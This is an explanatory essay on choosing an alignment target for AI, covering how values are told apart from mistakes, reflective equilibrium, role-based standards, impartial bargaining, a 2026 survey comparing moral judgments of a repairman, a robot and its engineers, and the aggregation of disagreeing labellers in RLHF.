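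People distinguish each other's values from their mistakes, and often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what a person is likely to value and how a roughly sensible person goes wrong. People can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. One might be that a choice made after someone points out a neglected fact is better evidence of values than the choice made before. If the committee member hears that B has three children and switches to B, the threshold was probably an oversight. If the member answers that the suffering is enormous either way, as one of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did, the threshold looks like a value.

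Another assumption is that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so their choices tend to improve as they think longer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that this assumption may avoid the problem. It would rule out the reversed explanation, because the choices of a person who always picked the worse option would get worse with more thought. It would also give an experimenter a reason to test whether the member starts counting children when given more time. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases are efficient shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved, but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice.

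Evidence about how a person reached a choice can also help, as an example from the same paper shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in the hand. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The two aims are opposites in this hand but lead to the same move. Anyone who could follow her reasoning would see whether it relied on her cards or on Bob's confidence.

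This is a point in favour of cognitive models, because they describe steps that can't be determined from the choices alone. But those steps have to be the ones the person really takes, which the kidney data can't establish, and the model's components have to represent what their labels say they do, such as an "estimate of Bob's hand". Even if we knew for certain that the committee member never considers the number of dependents, we'd still have to decide whether that was a mistake.

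An engineer who removes a bias from a model has to rely on somebody's view of what a bias is, and people disagree about such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

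### Revising judgments and principles together

Awad and colleagues propose a procedure for making such decisions openly. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people compare general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise one or the other until the two are consistent. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as formulas or code and measure the judgments by surveying representative samples of experts and the public. They then look for conflicts between the two in real, simulated or deliberately extreme test cases.

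One of the paper's examples is an algorithm that gives kidneys first to patients in better general health. The rule may seem reasonable until researchers run it on patient data and find that it disadvantages poorer people, who are more likely to have other illnesses. They then adjust the algorithm to reduce the bias and test it again. The result brings out a consideration that people cared about but hadn't mentioned when thinking about principles.

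Awad and colleagues suggest that an AI could also follow what the public would believe under ideal conditions, such as without ignorance, inattention or bias. They describe a kidney allocation project that first asks people which features of a patient are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. Researchers then estimate the weights of the relevant features from people's choices between patients, and can adjust those weights using evidence about what unbiased participants would choose. In effect, this adds a normative assumption that if people say race shouldn't count but it influences their choices, the AI should follow what they say.

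That is an easy case. For the committee member, the principle that every child counts equally conflicts with a verdict that treats one child like three, and the method doesn't determine which should be revised. Two research teams could resolve this conflict in opposite directions and both end up consistent. If a society's prejudices were consistent, the researchers would have no conflict to resolve.

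The process stops when principles and judgments agree closely enough, so someone has to choose the measure of agreement and the threshold. Awad and colleagues call "who decides whether an observed behavior is acceptable" a key question. Where ethical theory gives no clear answer, they suggest using voting theory and deliberative democracy, but they treat this as largely beyond the scope of their article and leave the practical steps for later. They also warn that the researchers likely to dominate the process come mostly from rich, educated, Western societies, and that the initial choice of whom to consult could skew the tools they build.

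### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences would be the wrong target even with the errors removed. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the values and reasons behind the ranking, so it's a poor guide to what the person would endorse in a new situation. Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons, as when people living under oppression stop wanting what they can't have. And some options can't be ranked, so a single score for each can't represent how a person values them. For example, someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom may find neither option better, and may not find them equally good either.

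Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about values. They propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A driverless car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes letting the user decide whether to emigrate and refusing to harm other people. They point out that much of RLHF already works this way. Developers typically ask labellers which answer better meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, so the labellers' own wishes as users have little influence.

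This criticism also applies to most cognitive models, since researchers fitted them to verdicts about people such as Hank, or John at the lake. A friend who learns of an affair may be right to reveal it, but many people might expect an assistant that learned of it while managing the couple's shared calendar to keep quiet. Psychologists could fit the same equations to judgments about what an assistant should do, so answering the objection requires changing the survey question more than the model.

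Standards can also be wrong, even when everyone negotiating them agrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond by setting conditions on the agreement. They favour the stricter view that developers should be able to justify a standard to each affected person on grounds that none could reasonably reject. Because real negotiations on this scale would rarely be possible, they would also accept norms that people would agree to if they could negotiate, citing virtual bargaining as a precedent. This again requires a model of what people would agree to and which objections are reasonable.

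### Taking the power out of the bargain

RRC already contains a model of agreement, but its ideal bargain favours the person with the stronger bargaining position. In the earlier example of two people dividing $10, the one who would get $4 if the talks failed ends up with $7. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, one of the 2026 commentaries on RRC, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. They think it could be used to identify principles for aligning AI and to guide an AI's own moral reasoning efficiently.

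One simple way to model impartiality, close to Rawls's, is to have the two people agree on a division before they know who will have the $4 to fall back on. The original bargain would then give each of them an even chance of $7 or $3. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a certain $5, so two such people would agree to split the money equally, though people who didn't mind risk would have no reason to prefer the equal split.

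Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that a theory needs principles of fairness beyond strategic self-interest even to explain how people judge unequal situations. If so, a more impartial version of RRC might also predict people's verdicts better, but that wouldn't be the reason to train an AI on it. If surveys found that most people thought the $7 split was fair, someone who wanted a descriptive model would have to drop the impartial version, while someone who wanted fair principles could keep it and conclude that most people were wrong. A developer who adopts the impartial version needs to decide in advance which of these to do, because otherwise no survey result could count against the theory.

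Lloyd raises the cases of animals and people not yet born as objections to RRC. Impartiality also doesn't settle whether the people deliberating have to imagine being one of them.

### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

A developer who follows public opinion still has to choose which opinion to follow. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

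| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman at the switch | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot at the switch | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike, and the 5.6-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Mentioning the engineers had the clearest effect. It lowered approval of the robot by about 9 points on the first question (p = 0.029) and 10 on the second (p = 0.008), although participants could have guessed that somebody had programmed it. On whether the diversion should happen, approval was 13 points lower for the engineers than for the robot described without mentioning them (p = 0.001). The comparisons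 between the engineers and the repairman were borderline (p = 0.050 and 0.058), so the study is weaker evidence that people hold designers to a stricter standard than they hold a person on the spot.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and people may object to the policy. Or they may object to handing such a decision to a machine. In the version with the programmed robot, about 12 per cent of participants gave this objection to delegation as a main reason, according to an LLM that sorted their comments. If delegation is what bothers people, training the robot to leave the switch alone wouldn't satisfy them, because the robot would still be making the decision and they would want a person to make it.

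For an AI that companies openly train and sell, the judgments people make when told about the training seem the better target. Users know, or will find out, that developers shaped what the AI does, and a target is fragile if people would reject it on learning this. On this evidence, it matters less whether the question is about the AI or its developers, since the last two rows differ by only 1 and 3 points. The wording of the question may matter more. About 13 per cent of participants answered the two questions differently, and most of them said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway.

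Refitting a model to such judgments would take more than this one scenario. A drop from 71 to 62 per cent could mean that people are more reluctant to accept any killing by a programmed machine, or that they give less weight to the number of lives it saves. These two explanations would lead to very different predictions if the train carried 400 miners. Chen and Xie also didn't say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might judge the second case more leniently. All the participants were American, and a majority approved of the diversion in every version.

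### Averaging people who disagree

Moral Machine answers also differed between countries, so a model of "human" judgment has to handle disagreement. Suppose 80 per cent of respondents give some feature a weight of +1 and 20 per cent give it −1. The average weight is 0.6. When two options differ only in that feature, the Bradley–Terry formula with the average weight predicts that 65 per cent of the smaller group will choose the option that has it, but only 27 per cent will. A hierarchical model with separate parameters for each group would keep both weights.

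Those parameters distinguish only the groups that a researcher has defined. If a community is split evenly between +1 and −1 but the researcher treats it as one group, the model records an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the usual assumption of a bell curve, it represents the two opposed camps as one mostly moderate group, with 38 per cent of people within half a point of zero, although nobody in the community is in that range.

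Keeping the disagreement also doesn't tell an AI what to do when it has to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which is often cited in favour of adding up preferences. If everyone obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI does too and always respects unanimous preferences, then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

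Better models of individuals would improve the estimates of each person's utility $U_i$, but no data on their choices can determine the weights $w_i$, which set how much each person counts. Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be anyone. That is a moral argument, and it also assumes that different people's utilities can be measured on the same scale.

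RLHF combines labels from many people by a rule, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that it's equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 labellers rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer B wins with 140 points, ahead of A with 120 and C with 40, although 60 per cent of the labellers prefer A to B. Without C, which every labeller ranks below B, A would have won. The AI's behaviour can therefore depend on which bad answers were included in the comparison.

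The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. If nine labellers find a joke mildly funny (+1 each) and one, who belongs to the group it mocks, finds it degrading (−8), the joke wins the vote nine to one, and even adding up the scores gives +1. The joke would fail under a rule that gives priority to the strongest objection. For judgments about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using rules of this kind or choosing labellers from the people most exposed to the harm, who often know more about its effects. They warn that if most labellers don't notice a form of discrimination, an AI trained on their pooled answers will almost certainly do harm. A cognitive model fitted to the same answers would miss that discrimination too.

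Some disagreements don't need settling, because different communities can use AI systems with different standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this wherever a system has little effect on outsiders. A chatbot that gives advice on etiquette could follow each country's customs without affecting people elsewhere. This is harder with a driverless car, because the pedestrians in its path may not share the values of the people who chose its settings.
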